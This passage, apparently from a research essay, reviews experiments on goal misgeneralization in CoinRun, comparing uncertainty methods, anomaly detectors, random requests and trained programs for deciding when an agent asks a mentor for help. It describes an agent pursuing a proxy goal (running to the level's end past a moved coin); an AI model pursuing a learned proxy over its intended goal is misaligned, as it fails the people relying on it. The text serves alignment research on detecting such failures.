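If designers cannot produce the unusual situations in advance, the agent could ask for help when it meets them. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). Their agent had trained with the coin always at the end of the level, and its mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move. The experimenters ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin when it asked for help on the same share of moves.

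The first five methods used the agent's uncertainty about its move to decide when it should ask for help. In one, the agent asked whenever the probability of its most likely move fell below a threshold taken from its training levels. All five did better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. It seldom asked when it met the coin in an unusual place, because it was set on running right and had no reason to be uncertain about that move.

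The experimenters then used an anomaly detector, a network trained to recognize what is typical of the training levels and flag anything far from it. It did slightly better than the uncertainty methods when applied to the screen image and clearly better when applied to the agent's activations, but in the latter case its requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

In a control test, an agent that requested help at random moments did significantly better than the uncertainty methods and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests spread the mentor's moves over the whole level, so some came before the agent had passed the coin. Scoring higher with help than without it is therefore weak evidence that an agent can detect when it needs help, since almost any share of moves by a competent mentor will raise the score.

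To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when to ask, directly on the levels with moved coins. Both did far better than all the other methods. The one that was given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that was given only the agent's activations asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. This second program had learned to ask near ledges, where a good jump often led to the coin.

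Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which may be too strong. The second program's result shows only that it found no useful information about the coin in the activations it received. Earlier layers might still detect the coin, and Langosco's agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Even so, training gave the agent no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, so methods that rely on the agent's own representations to detect unusual situations also miss the difference.

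Later tests support this. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method came first in more than three. Asking for help at random, with a well-chosen frequency, was again among the strong methods. In 15 environments, programs trained on the test conditions to decide when to ask did better if they saw the raw observations than if they saw only the agent's internal states. However, the paper's version of CoinRun made the levels harder instead of moving the coin, so it tested whether an agent notices a lack of skill more than whether it notices a wrong goal.

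*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small test in which the goal moved. The agent could store earlier advice and was supposed to discard it when its uncertainty rose. It took 150 episodes to recover, compared with 92 for an agent that stored no advice. The paper concludes that uncertainty alone did not detect the moved goal quickly enough. But the agents had used nearly all their requests for advice before the goal moved, so this is weak evidence about the method.

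*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a more hopeful result, that an agent with a mentor can learn to do well even where some mistakes are permanent. Its average regret and average number of requests for help per step both shrink towards zero over time. This agent learns from the mentor's answers and applies them to similar situations, whereas the CoinRun agent's weights never changed, so it would run past the next coin as soon as the help stopped. The proof also requires a suitable measure of similarity. If the measure ignored the coin, a level with a moved coin would look familiar and the agent might not ask for help.

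### What the designer has to know

The approaches differ mainly in what the designer must have before the agent goes wrong:

| Approach | Must the designer know the proxy? | Distinguishing situations needed in advance | Source of correct feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the coin or cheese | usually yes | yes, often enough and costly enough for the proxy | the game's reward |
| Minimax regret | no | yes, but they can be rare | the game's reward and a good estimate of the best possible result |
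| Language-model feedback | no, if the model identifies it | yes, to collect runs for judging | the language model |
| Asking a mentor | no | no | a mentor who is available during use |

Moving the reward is the simplest remedy when the designer already suspects what the proxy is, and it has the most direct evidence behind it. Regret training is better when the proxy is unknown but the generator is flexible and the reward can be trusted everywhere. Chess meets both conditions because a program can set up any legal position and the rules define the result of every finished game. It is still hard to estimate how well the network could have done in positions too complicated for a tablebase.

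A language model is most useful when the designer can produce unusual situations but cannot automatically score the agent's behaviour in them. In the maze, a few lines of code could have done the language model's job, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would judge behaviour that is hard to score. Asking a mentor is the only one of these remedies that still applies when the designer has no situation, before the agent is put to use, that distinguishes the proxy from the real goal. But the agent must ask before it makes the mistake, and in CoinRun it usually asked too late.
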